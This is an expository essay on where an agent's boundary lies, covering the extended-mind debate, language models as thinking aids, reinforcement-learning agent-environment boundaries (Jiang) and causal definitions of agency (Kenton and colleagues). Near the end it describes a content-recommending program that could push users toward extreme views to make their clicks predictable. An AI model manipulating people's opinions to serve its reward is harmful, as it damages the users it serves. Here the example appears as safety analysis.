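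Clark replied that the argument never relied on connection alone. A single neurone doesn't think either, but it is part of a thinking system because of what it contributes. This answers the simplest form of the objection, since the argument about Otto depends on what the notebook does for him, but it leaves open which contributions count. O'Regan (2010), in *Re-Thinking the Extended Mind*, argues that the case for extended minds supports only the weaker conclusion that some of the things that make mental states possible are outside the head. To establish more, its supporters need a "mark of the mental", a test that separates the parts of a mental state from whatever merely enables it.

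Adams and Aizawa proposed such a mark. They think that mental states must have some meaning of their own, whereas ink on a page has meaning only because people have agreed how to read it. Clark answered that picturing a diagram of overlapping circles in your head is thinking, even though the meaning of the circles is a convention. Adams and Aizawa can still say that the brain activity behind the picture has a meaning that doesn't depend on convention. Neither side has a mark that the other accepts, so O'Regan's demand remains unmet.

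### A mind that uses a tool

In 2004 Robert Rupert accepted nearly everything Clark and Chalmers say about Otto's dependence on his notebook but offered an alternative view, the hypothesis of embedded cognition. On this view, minds rely heavily on things around them, but those things remain tools. Rupert argued that this explains behaviour just as well and requires a less drastic change to how we think about minds.

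An experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, which Clark describes in *The Active Body*, shows how hard it is to choose between the two views. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the pattern both before and after picking up each block, apparently remembering only the block's colour or position from each glance. When a program changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they usually didn't notice. Clark concludes that people solve problems with whatever mix of memory, movement and outside objects takes the least effort, and that it doesn't especially matter which of these are in the head. But Rupert can accept all of this and still say that the participants used the screen as a tool to save effort, since the eye movements would be the same on either view.

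Rupert also denied that a notebook works like memory. People who have learned to pair one word with another find it harder to learn a new partner for the first word, but Otto can cross out the old partner and write the new one as easily as he wrote the original. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues similarly that human memory reconstructs what it recalls, so the notebook doesn't play the same role. Popple accepts that a thing's role determines whether it is part of a mind, and so disputes only the third step of the argument.

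One reply is that these comparisons are too detailed. According to *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, the parity principle is about what people can achieve with the help of an outside object, and the object need not work the way a brain does. Robert Wilson and Clark, quoted in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, go further and expect the inner and outer parts to be very different but closely integrated. This is plausible, since paper is useful partly because it doesn't forget the way people do. But if the notebook can be very unlike memory, supporters can no longer argue from its likeness to Inga's memory, and they have to say how much integration is enough.

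Rupert also argued that psychologists need to study something that lasts. For example, a child learning to read uses many books and pencils over several years, but it is the child who learns. Clark and Chalmers agree that the brain and body form a portable set of resources worth studying on their own. They add that an outside object can also be a reliable resource, like the slide rule an engineer always carries on a belt.

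The best boundary may therefore depend on what we want to explain, as Bateson thought about the blind man's stick. A study of how Otto's disease progresses should leave the notebook out, or it would miss how much he has forgotten. Someone predicting where he will go this afternoon needs to include it. Rupert's objection is the most damaging of the three because it shows that we can make equally good predictions without assuming an extended mind. But this doesn't show that the notebook is outside the mind, so his argument depends on preferring the smaller change to our ideas.

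Some researchers have tried to use Markov blankets to settle whether the notebook is part of its user's mind. *There is no “inference within a model”* objects that the way they use Markov blankets makes everything that makes up a mind internal to it by definition.

### Beliefs in unread books

The argument about Otto relies on functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of what it does. Functionalists like their theory partly because it allows for minds very different from ours, such as a Martian that could feel pain or remember an address without having neurones.

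In 2009 Mark Sprevak argued that this generosity has absurd results. A Martian might store its memories as ink marks inside its head. Some might be memories it was born with and had never used, but a functionalist who is generous to Martians should still count them as beliefs. By the parity principle, it can't matter whether the ink is inside or outside the head. Someone who walks into a library would then believe what is in every book there, without having read any of them. Sprevak accepted that functionalism implies that minds extend, and rejected functionalism because of this absurd result.

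Clark and Chalmers's four conditions would exclude the library, since the visitor has never relied on the unread books or accepted what is in them. Sprevak answers that the Martian's inborn memories fail some of the same conditions, so it would be unfair to apply them only outside the head. A defender can avoid the unfairness by applying them inside the head as well, and Clark and Chalmers already lean this way. They imagine a woman who can recover a memory only with great effort or a psychotherapist's help, and say we might hesitate to call that memory a belief.

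This reply deals fairly well with beliefs, although it means that people have fewer beliefs than we usually assume. It works less well for abilities. Sprevak also imagined someone who owns a computer program that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar but has never run it. If a Martian had the same unused ability in its head, we would probably count it as part of the Martian's mind. Conditions about trust and past acceptance don't clearly explain why the program is different.

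### Whether the self extends too

Three conclusions are easy to confuse in this debate:

- A process extends: turning the shape on the Tetris screen is a step in the player's thinking.
- A mind extends: the entry in the notebook is part of one of Otto's beliefs.
- A self extends: the notebook is part of Otto.

Clark and Chalmers point out that someone could accept the first conclusion and still hold that all beliefs and experiences are in the brain, so they need the Otto example as well as the Tetris one. They argue only briefly for the third conclusion, near the end of their paper. They say that our beliefs are part of who we are, including the ones we aren't thinking about. If some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, then Otto himself is a combination of a living body and outside resources. They think the only consistent alternative is to limit the self to whatever it is conscious of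 at the moment.

Only the third conclusion bears directly on where an agent ends, and it doesn't follow from the others. Olson argues in *The Extended Self* (2011) that it follows from the extended mind thesis only if thinking beings are literally bundles of mental states. If Otto is a bundle of beliefs, desires and memories, and one of them is partly on paper, then some of the paper is part of Otto. But if he is a living organism that has beliefs, one of his beliefs could be partly on paper without the paper being part of him. Similarly, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, but the baby isn't part of her.

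This also allows for an alternative other than Clark and Chalmers's. Otto could be an organism that ends at its skin but has many lasting beliefs, some in his brain and some on paper. He would still have all the psychological continuity they want to protect.

An extended Otto would also raise a problem like the one about Charlie, who shared her room with 1,023 rival collections of atoms. The man, not counting the notebook, still has a living brain and is walking along 53rd Street. Either he thinks, in which case he and the extended Otto are two thinkers where we count one, or he has no thoughts even though he is alive and awake.

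Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, accepts that the mind can extend but denies that the self does. On his view, the belief about the museum can belong to a larger system that includes Otto and the notebook, without the notebook being part of Otto. But Clark and Chalmers wanted to explain Otto's walk to the museum by his desire and his belief. If the belief belongs to the larger system, then either that system must also want to see the exhibition, or the desire and the belief that explain the walk belong to different things.

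A better argument for an extended agent might start from Otto's habits. He writes things down because he relies on the notebook, and doing so lets him keep relying on it. This is arguably a self-maintaining loop of the kind that Barandiaran and colleagues accept as the basis of an individual. If so, there would be a reason to treat Otto and the notebook as one system, regardless of where his beliefs are.

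### Trusting a language model

Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, whereas a language model can produce answers its user has never seen. In a 2025 article on generative AI, Clark argued that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and outside resources, and that AI can be one of those resources. We can use the four conditions from 1998 to compare the notebook with two things an AI assistant does, answering a new question and keeping a note that its user asked it to keep:

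| Condition | Otto's notebook | A new answer from the assistant | A note the assistant keeps for its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | For some users | For some users |
| Ready access | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Automatic trust | Yes | Only if the user doesn't check | Often |
| Past endorsement | Yes | No | Yes |

The stored note is much like an entry in Otto's notebook, and anyone who accepts that his mind extends to the notebook should probably accept that the user's mind extends to the note. The new answer is harder to count as part of the user's mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people shouldn't automatically accept a language model's answers, and that automatic acceptance is the main way teams of humans and AI go wrong. A careful user checks the answers and so doesn't meet the condition of automatic trust. The paper concludes that a well-used model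 is "consulted, not extended".

If that is right, the people whose minds extend into a language model are the ones who use it badly. This is odd, but it doesn't refute the extended mind thesis, because people can also have badly formed beliefs in their heads. Supporters could instead drop the requirement of automatic trust, since Inga's memory of an address would still be part of her mind if she doubted it and checked a map. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic trust. But without that requirement, it is harder to say why Otto's notebook differs from an encyclopaedia he often consults.

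Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think generative AI needs its own category. Their word "midtended", which combines "intended" and "extended", describes creative work that is partly the person's own and partly the AI's, such as a paragraph in which the software suggests how each sentence might end. There may then be no simple answer to whether the writer meant a particular phrase, a problem that doesn't arise with Otto's notebook.

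An AI system can also change without its user doing anything. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) asks who should own and control the devices that people think with. Oliveira (2025), in *Repensando as interações humano-IA por meio da mantenabilidade*, worries that AI that understands human psychology could change people's aims without their intending it, and proposes a condition of "maintainability" as a safeguard. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone else put in his notebook, and gave no firm answer. The same question can arise for millions of users at once when a company updates its assistant.

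Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) also asked, in *ChatGPT, extended*, whether an outside memory can extend a language model itself. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions in Clark's style. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored them in a database. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to the model with the question. They concluded that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system. One clear difference is that Otto decides when to open his notebook, whereas the app searches the database before the model receives the question.

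Even if an AI system is part of someone's thinking, the agent may still be the person alone. *论人机混合认知系统中人工智能的认知地位*, a 2026 paper on the status of AI in systems that combine humans and machines, takes this position. It accepts that AI can function as part of a cognitive system but argues that the AI's place there depends on what the human delegates to it, and that the AI has no independent authority as an agent. Olson's argument is compatible with this view, since a person's thinking can extend into a machine without the machine becoming part of the person.

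Some practical questions don't depend on whether the notebook is part of Otto. Taking it away would leave him unable to find the museum either way. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) likewise argues that a company needs a good reason to disrupt an AI system that people rely on for reasoning, even if the system only supports their thinking from outside.

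## A game-playing program and the line around it

An entry in Otto's notebook is either something he remembers or something he observes, depending on where we draw his boundary. We face the same choice with programs that learn to play video games, but it is easier to study there because anyone can read the code and calculate which results depend on the boundary.

Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In their classic textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the part that learns and decides the "agent" and everything else the "environment".

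### States, rewards and values

One chapter of the book, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, uses the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent receives the current state, which here is whether the battery is high or low.
2. It chooses an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go back to the charger.
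3. The environment returns a reward and a new state. Each can earns 1, and running the battery flat, so that someone has to rescue the robot, costs 3.

The chances of each new state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and a problem that has it is a Markov decision process. A policy gives an action for each state, for example "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

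The agent tries to earn as much as it can over time, even if that means a smaller reward now. Later rewards usually count for less, so each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total that the agent can expect:

v(s) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, starting in s and following π

Suppose the robot always waits, people bring it one can per step, and γ is 0.9. The value is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A value function gives such a number for every state.

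The optimal value function, Q∗, gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a particular state and chooses as well as possible from then on. An agent with Q∗ could pick the action with the highest value in each state, so many learning programs estimate it.

### What the agent can change at will

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This puts a robot's motors, joints and sensors outside the agent, along with a person's muscles, bones and eyes. In the can-collecting robot, the agent is only the software that chooses between searching, waiting and recharging. The battery, which the agent observes, is part of its environment, and so is the software that steers the robot and closes its gripper. This boundary is well inside the skin, while counting a stick or a notebook as part of an agent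 would put the boundary beyond it.

The rule also places the computation of the reward outside the agent, even if it happens inside the robot's casing. Otherwise, the robot could set its own count of cans and would not need to collect any. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". The agent may know exactly how its rewards work, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

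However, as with Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, we have to decide which agent we mean before we can apply the rule, so the rule is more useful for checking a boundary than for finding one. In one of the chapter's exercises, the reader has to decide where to draw the line for someone driving a car. The driver's actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, the turning force of the tyres on the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. The exercise gives no answer, but according to the chapter, the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes it. One robot can contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the state that another observes.

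Taken strictly, the rule would also leave very little inside the agent. A learning program can't set its own stored numbers to arbitrary values, because a fixed procedure updates them, so its memory would be part of its environment. Sutton and Barto don't draw this conclusion, so they presumably mean the rule more loosely.

### Shrinking the screen

Atari video games are a standard test for reinforcement learning. The original images are high-resolution, so programs usually shrink each one before a neural network uses it to estimate Q∗. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that we can count the shrinking as either the environment's last step or the agent's first.

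Call the full screen x, the shrunken image φ(x), and the network g. The two descriptions are:

- Shrinking belongs to the agent: the state is x, and the agent's estimate for an action a is f(x, a) = g(φ(x), a).
- Shrinking belongs to the environment: the state is φ(x), and the agent's estimate is g(φ(x), a).

The estimate is the same number either way, so the program learns the same things and presses the same buttons.

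Q∗ can still differ depending on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose two full screends differ by one pixel in the position of a ball, and shrinking makes them identical. The ball is about to score a point on one screen and to miss on the other. If nothing else in the game matters, the full screens have values of 1 and 0. If the two screens are equally common, the shrunken image has a value of 0.5. Each value is correct for its own boundary, so saying that the program learns "the" optimal value function is ambiguous unless the boundary is specified.

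A shrunken image may lack information that affects what happens next, in which case it doesn't have the Markov property. Jiang therefore treats the whole history of images and actions as the state, so his argument about the boundary still applies.

### One problem, two guarantees

Researchers try to prove guarantees about how well a program will perform under certain assumptions. Jiang uses a small example to show that moving the agent's boundary can change such a guarantee, even if nothing else changes.

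Each round of the example lasts one step. The program is given context A or context B with equal probability, and it has only one available action. The reward is 1 in context A and 0 in context B. The program's only candidate function for predicting rewards predicts 0.5 for both contexts. The program earns 0.5 on average whatever anyone assumes about it.

The standard guarantee for problems like this is:

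value of the learned policy ≥ v∗ − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

Here v∗ is the best average reward that any policy could earn. C measures how well the data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. The first error, ε, comes from limited data or imperfect fitting, and we can set it to 0. The second, ε′, is the average squared gap between the best candidate function and Q∗, which in a one-step problem is the expected reward.

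| | Contexts A and B kept separate | Contexts merged into one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction (Q∗) | 1 for A, 0 for B | 0.5 |
| Candidate's prediction | 0.5 for both | 0.5 |
| Average squared gap (ε′) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Merging the contexts gives a perfect guarantee, while separating them guarantees only a reward of at least 0, which is useless because no reward in this problem is below 0. Nothing in the program distinguishes the two versions, because its only function gives the same answer for A and B.

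In the example, a theorist could choose the boundary that gives the better guarantee, because there are two boundaries and we know both. But a theorist could draw the boundary at many places between an Atari game's memory and the last layer of a neural network, and Jiang notes that we may not be aware of some of them. He accepts that special fixes might work for particular problems, but he wants a method that works for all of them.

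### What depends on the boundary

Jiang lists the standard quantities in reinforcement learning that change when the boundary moves. One of them, the Bellman error, needs some explanation. Q∗ satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = expected value of r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)

The value of taking an action is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The Bellman error measures how far a candidate function is from satisfying this equation. The example with two contexts has no next state, so the average squared Bellman error is 0.25 if the contexts are separate and 0 if they are merged.

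| Quantity | Changes with the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward that a given policy earns from the usual starting states | No | Anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the rewards |
| Behaviour of a program that uses states only through its candidate functions | No | The functions give the same numbers under either description |
| Value functions, including Q∗ | Yes | They give a number for each state, and the boundary decides what the states are |
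| Best policy and best achievable average reward | Yes | A policy can do better if its states separate more situations |
| Bellman error of a single function | Yes | It depends on what follows each state on average |

Sutton and Barto's textbook already contained carefully built examples showing that a program can't learn the Bellman error of a single function, even from unlimited data. Jiang thinks we should expect this, because the same data are compatible with either boundary and so can't determine a quantity that depends on which one we choose. He doesn't conclude that programs designed to reduce the Bellman error are mistaken. The ones he discusses don't estimate it directly, and the error may be well defined relative to a suitable set of candidate functions.

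### An expert that sees too much

The boundary can matter in practice when one program learns by imitating another. The program being imitated is often Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations from the current position before choosing a move. It has to restore the game to that position repeatedly, and the easiest way is to copy the computer's memory.

The copied memory includes the generator that produces the game's "random" events. The moves alone determine how the game continues from that copy, so a search can choose moves based on random events that haven't happened yet. Jiang calls this extreme choice "boundary 0". The learner that imitates the expert usually gets only the screen as input, so it can't use this hidden information.

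Jiang constructs a case in which such demonstrations are useless. The numbers here are added for illustration. A game ends in either a red room or a blue room, each with two buttons. Pressing the left button in the red room or the right button in the blue room gives a reward of 1, and the other buttons give nothing. One route leads to the red room 90% of the time, and another leads there 50% of the time.

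A learner that can't see the colour should take the first route and press the left button, which earns 0.9 on average. An expert that can see the colour always presses the correct button, so it earns 1 on either route and has no reason to prefer the first. Its demonstrations therefore don't help the learner choose a route. Weighting the demonstrations by what they earned doesn't help either, since they all earned 1.

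Moving the boundary has changed both the best policy and the best achievable reward. This is an extreme case, and an expert in a real game may still teach a learner a lot. But a designer who copies the memory for convenience may be comparing the learner with an expert that has an unfair advantage.

### Assumptions that data cannot check

Many guarantees depend on realisability, the assumption that Q∗ is among the program's candidate functions. In the example with two contexts, this assumption holds if the contexts are merged but not if they are separate. Jiang also proves that a program sometimes can't check the assumption, however much data it collects.

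Imagine a game with so many different screens that the program never sees the same one twice. Each screen pays either 1 or 0, and the program's only candidate function predicts 0.5 for all of them. There are two possibilities:

- Every payment is the result of a fair coin toss, so 0.5 is the correct expected reward for every screen.
- Every screen has a fixed payment, chosen at random before the game began, so 0.5 is wrong for every screen.

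In both cases the data are ones and zeros with no pattern. For any amount of data, there is a game with enough screens that no method can do noticeably better than guessing which possibility is true.

Going back to the same screen would help distinguish a fixed reward from a coin toss, because only the coin toss could give a different result. Simulators allow this, but the real world rarely does. Even in a simulator, "the same state" could mean the same picture or the same contents of the computer's memory, and these correspond to different boundaries.

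The proof describes a worst case. The fixed payments are random, so nothing the program learns about one screen applies to another. In most real games, similar screens tend to have similar values, so a designer has at least some evidence about whether a candidate function is suitable. But that evidence relies on an assumption that the proof doesn't make.

### An analysis that works for any boundary

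Jiang's solution is to state the assumptions using only numbers that don't change with the boundary. These are the outputs of the candidate functions, averaged over situations that the program's possible policies would lead to. He calls such an analysis boundary-invariant, because its assumptions and guarantee stay the same wherever we draw the line.

For one-step problems, he no longer requires a function that predicts correctly in every state. One of the candidates, f, has to meet two weaker conditions:

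- Correct on average: for every policy that the candidates could recommend, f's average prediction equals the average reward.
- Identifiable from errors: any other candidate's average squared error exceeds f's by exactly the average squared difference between the two functions.

In the example with two contexts, the prediction of 0.5 meets the first condition under either boundary, because the average reward is 0.5. It meets the second because there are no other candidates. The new guarantee is:

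value of the learned policy ≥ value of f's policy − 2√(Cε)

With ε set to 0, this gives 0.5 whether the contexts are separate or merged.

Another of Jiang's examples shows a problem that the second condition is needed to rule out. In it, contexts A and B both pay 0.5. One candidate predicts 1 for A and 0 for B, which is correct on average. The other predicts 0.6 for both. The first has an average squared error of 0.25 and the second only 0.01, so a program that minimises squared error picks the candidate that is wrong on average.

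Jiang extends the analysis to Fitted Q-Iteration, a method for problems with many steps that served as a prototype for a well-known Atari program. It repeatedly replaces its current function with the candidate that has the smallest average value of:

(f(s, a) − r − γ max f′(s′, a′))²

Here f′ is the function from the previous round, so each round fits a new function to the reward plus the old function's highest estimate for the next state. The usual proofs work one state at a time. Jiang can't do that without choosing a boundary, so he has to build a replacement for Q∗ from averages alone.

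In a one-step problem, the new guarantee is at least as strong as the old one if both of Jiang's conditions hold and ε is no more than half of ε′. He expects the advantage to extend further but leaves the harder cases, where the conditions fail, to later work. Unlike realisability, his assumptions can in principle be confirmed with data to any accuracy, but a full check would have to cover every candidate function and a large number of possible situations. He says his test for whether an analysis is boundary-invariant is not perfectly rigorous.

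The new guarantee compares the program with a policy based on its own candidate functions. A designer can't use it to work out how much better a program could do with the full screen, because the best reward available from the full screen depends on a boundary that includes the screen's details. Jiang does not recommend abandoning the older kind of analysis, which makes stronger assumptions and is easier to work with.

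### Boundaries that move as an agent learns

Jiang's examples allow several boundaries, but each one stays fixed while the program learns. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests instead that the division between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment, and uses these changes to define what it means for an agent to build knowledge.

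Someone learning to drive, for example, starts with turning the wheel as her action and watches to see where the car goes. After years of practice, "take the next left" may work as a single action, which moves her boundary from the steering wheel to the road. But under Sutton and Barto's rule, the car's path would still be outside her, because even an expert can skid on ice. A boundary that grows with skill needs a lower standard than absolute control, such as reliable control. That boundary would be vague, because reliability comes in degrees.

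Reinforcement learning has few tools for describing changes like this. It has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no agreed general model of an agent. A particular learning method is only one example of an agent, just as a particular game is only one example of an environment. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the lack of a general model makes the boundary between agent and environment harder to study. They credit the observation that this model is missing to Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 note, *What is an agent?*.

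*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) traces the clean boundary between agent and environment in the standard theory to the Markov property. If the current state contains everything relevant, the agent only has to choose what to do next. If it doesn't, the agent can benefit from rearranging its surroundings, for example by writing a note or tidying a workbench. Its actions then help to create the states it will act on later, which makes the boundary less clear. Otto and his notebook are one of the paper's main examples.

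Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that maximising reward is not enough to explain or teach note-taking, because writing a note brings no immediate reward. They propose a second principle, coherence, a drive towards a good fit between an agent and its environment. But a useful note increases later rewards, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to write it. They accept that note-taking may end up maximising reward and deny only that reward drives it. Learning to take notes is difficult, but better ways of connecting actions to distant rewards might solve this without a second principle. Their mathematical account of coherence is so far only a sketch.

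The environment can also change because other agents are learning. Suppose two robots have to lift a crate together, and each learns separately. For the first robot, the second is part of the environment. If the second robot lifts 90% of the time, the first robot's attempts succeed 90% of the time. If the second robot changes its policy and lifts only half the time, the same action succeeds half the time, although the crate and the laws of physics haven't changed.

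Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes this by averaging over what the other agent does:

P′(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of P(s′ | s, a, b) × π(b | s)

P gives the probability of each next state s′ when the first agent takes action a and the second takes action b. The second agent's policy π gives the probability of each b. P′ is the environment the first agent faces, and it changes whenever π does, even though P stays fixed.

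Some habits can survive these changes for a while. Malenfant looks at patterns that appear in most successful attempts at a task, such as finding a key, reaching a door and then opening it. He proves that a pattern that starts out common enough will stay common for at least a certain number of attempts. This guaranteed period roughly doubles if the other agents learn half as fast. It is shorter when success is rare, because a small change across all attempts can be a large change among the few successful ones.

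Malenfant concludes that learning by other agents "makes the boundary move", using "boundary" in the sense of Abel and colleagues, who treat it as part of a reference frame. In the crate example, though, the first robot has the same inputs and outputs throughout, so its boundary arguably stays the same while the environment changes. We could also draw one boundary around both robots, in which case the change in the second robot's policy would be inside the agent and the environment would not have changed.

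## A thermostat and the people who designed it

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on and off to keep the room near a chosen temperature. It acts on its surroundings and seems to have a goal, but most people would hesitate to call it an agent. Daniel Dennett asked what principle could tell us whether a thermostat, a robot or a rock rolling down a hill has agency. Under one such principle, based on cause and effect, the answer for the thermostat depends on whether we draw the boundary around it alone or include the people who designed it.

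### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do:

- Physical stance: apply the laws of physics to its parts.
- Design stance: assume that it will do what its designers built it to do.
- Intentional stance: treat it as a rational agent, and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

Dennett (1981) acknowledged in *True Believers* that people argue about whether animals, infants, computers and robots have beliefs. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett thinks we take the intentional stance because it gives correct predictions where the other stances would do less well, and he sometimes extends it even to a thermostat.

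From the intentional stance, the thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will help. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses this description in terms of a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else, so saying that the animal wants food unites behaviour that physiology would treat separately. A thermostat presumably fails this condition, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

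*The intentional stance*, a page of Lancaster University course material, presents Dennett's argument that agency is more than an observer's interpretation, even if it depends on which predictions we find useful. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and so would never need to think of us as having beliefs. He argued that they would still miss something "perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe. For example, someone who wants to be home by six may walk, drive or take a train. The physics is different each time, but the person still ends up at home.

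### A test based on cause and effect

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water, so watching it can't show that it has no such goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock doesn't meet it, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

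They make this precise with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Their models have ordinary variables for what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse runs, and mechanism variables for the rules behind those events, such as how slippery the floor is or what policy the mouse follows.

The definition concerns lasting changes to a mechanism variable, such as putting the cheese in a new place most days, which the mouse can learn about over many rounds. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, changes only an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

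### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can run left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

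Running right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Running left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The first product in each line is the chance that the mouse doesn't slip and finds the cheese on the side it meant to go to. The second is the chance that it slips and finds the cheese on the other side.

If the cheese is on the right with a probability of only 0.1, the two totals swap, and a mouse that has learned this runs left. The mouse would also run left if the cheese were usually on the right but the ice sent the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. If both changed, running right would be best again. The mouse adapts its policy to what its actions would lead to, so it is an agent.

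Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into a procedure that someone could in principle carry out as an experiment:

1. Choose the variables. Here they are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese, each with its own mechanism.
2. Test every pair. Vary one variable, hold all the others fixed except one, and see whether that one responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them. The mouse's policy turns out to respond to the ice and to where the cheese usually is.
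3. Separate goals from means. Arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.
4. Check that the policy adapts because of its consequences. Arrange things so that the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. The mouse then stops adapting to where the cheese usually is, so it had been adapting because its choice made a difference.

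The procedure labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese its goal. If a system contains several decisions and goals, the procedure groups the ones that these tests connect into the same agent. It finds no agents in a system where no mechanism responds to any other.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions. For example, each agent must always choose the best policy available to it, and the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism freely. Few real systems allow this, though simulations may.

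The procedure also goes wrong when two agents share a goal. In one of the paper's examples, a human knows what she wants and a robot tries to help her get it by watching what she does. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent because it groups decisions by the goals they serve, regardless of whose body carries them out. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it.

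### Leaving the choice out of the model

The procedure can't determine which variables a model should include. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits the real decision, the procedure labels the decision's immediate effects as decisions, and if a model omits the real goal, the procedure labels the goal's immediate causes as goals.

Suppose we apply this procedure to the mouse and record only its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mouse ends up on the right in 75% of rounds when the cheese is usually there, but in only 25% when the cheese is usually on the left. Its position responds to where the cheese usually is, and would stop responding if position made no difference to getting the cheese. So the procedure now labels the position as the decision.

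In the full model, the mouse chooses and then may slip, but in the smaller model slipping is part of how the "decision" comes about. This in effect puts the ice inside the agent's boundary, along with the mouse. The combined agent gets the cheese only 70% of the time, whereas an agent that could really choose its position would always be on the right and get the cheese 90% of the time. The smaller model therefore violates the assumption that agents choose the best available policy, and the proof of correctness no longer applies to it.

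Kenton and colleagues give a similar example in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a manufacturer makes it, and its readings are either correct or not. The table shows what the procedure finds in both examples:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse's choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese |
| Mouse's choice, position | Choice | Position |
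| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They consider all three thermometer models reasonable. We can say that someone chose a blueprint to get correct readings, or that someone chose a kind of thermometer to get them. Each model contains an agent, but what the agent does and wants differs between models.

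### Including the design process

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooling machine but keeps the old thermostat. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the machine on and makes the room colder. It never reverses its rule, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by the causal definition. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

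They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. After training, developers often freeze a program's policy so that it no longer learns. If the program's actions then start to have different effects, it keeps following the same policy, but retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different one. The training process therefore counts as an agent, while the trained policy generally does not. A program that keeps learning while in use might count as an agent by itself.

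Whether we include the training process can affect whether a system seems safe. A program that recommends online content might push people towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and his colleagues proposed rewarding such a program for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers usually build such models from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the model and then what the program learned to recommend. So the program would be adapting to how it influences people, which by the causal definition is evidence that it influences them in pursuit of its goal. Everitt's diagram didn't show how developers obtained the model, so readers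 couldn't see this from it.

However, the test becomes very easy to pass once it includes the creation process. A hammer together with its designers also passes, because they would have made it differently if nails were softer. In both cases it is the designers who adapt, and they are already agents. The thermostat result therefore explains where the thermostat's apparent purpose comes from, but it is a weak reason to treat the thermostat and its designers as a single agent. The case for combining a policy with its training is stronger, because the training process affects the world only through the policies it produces.

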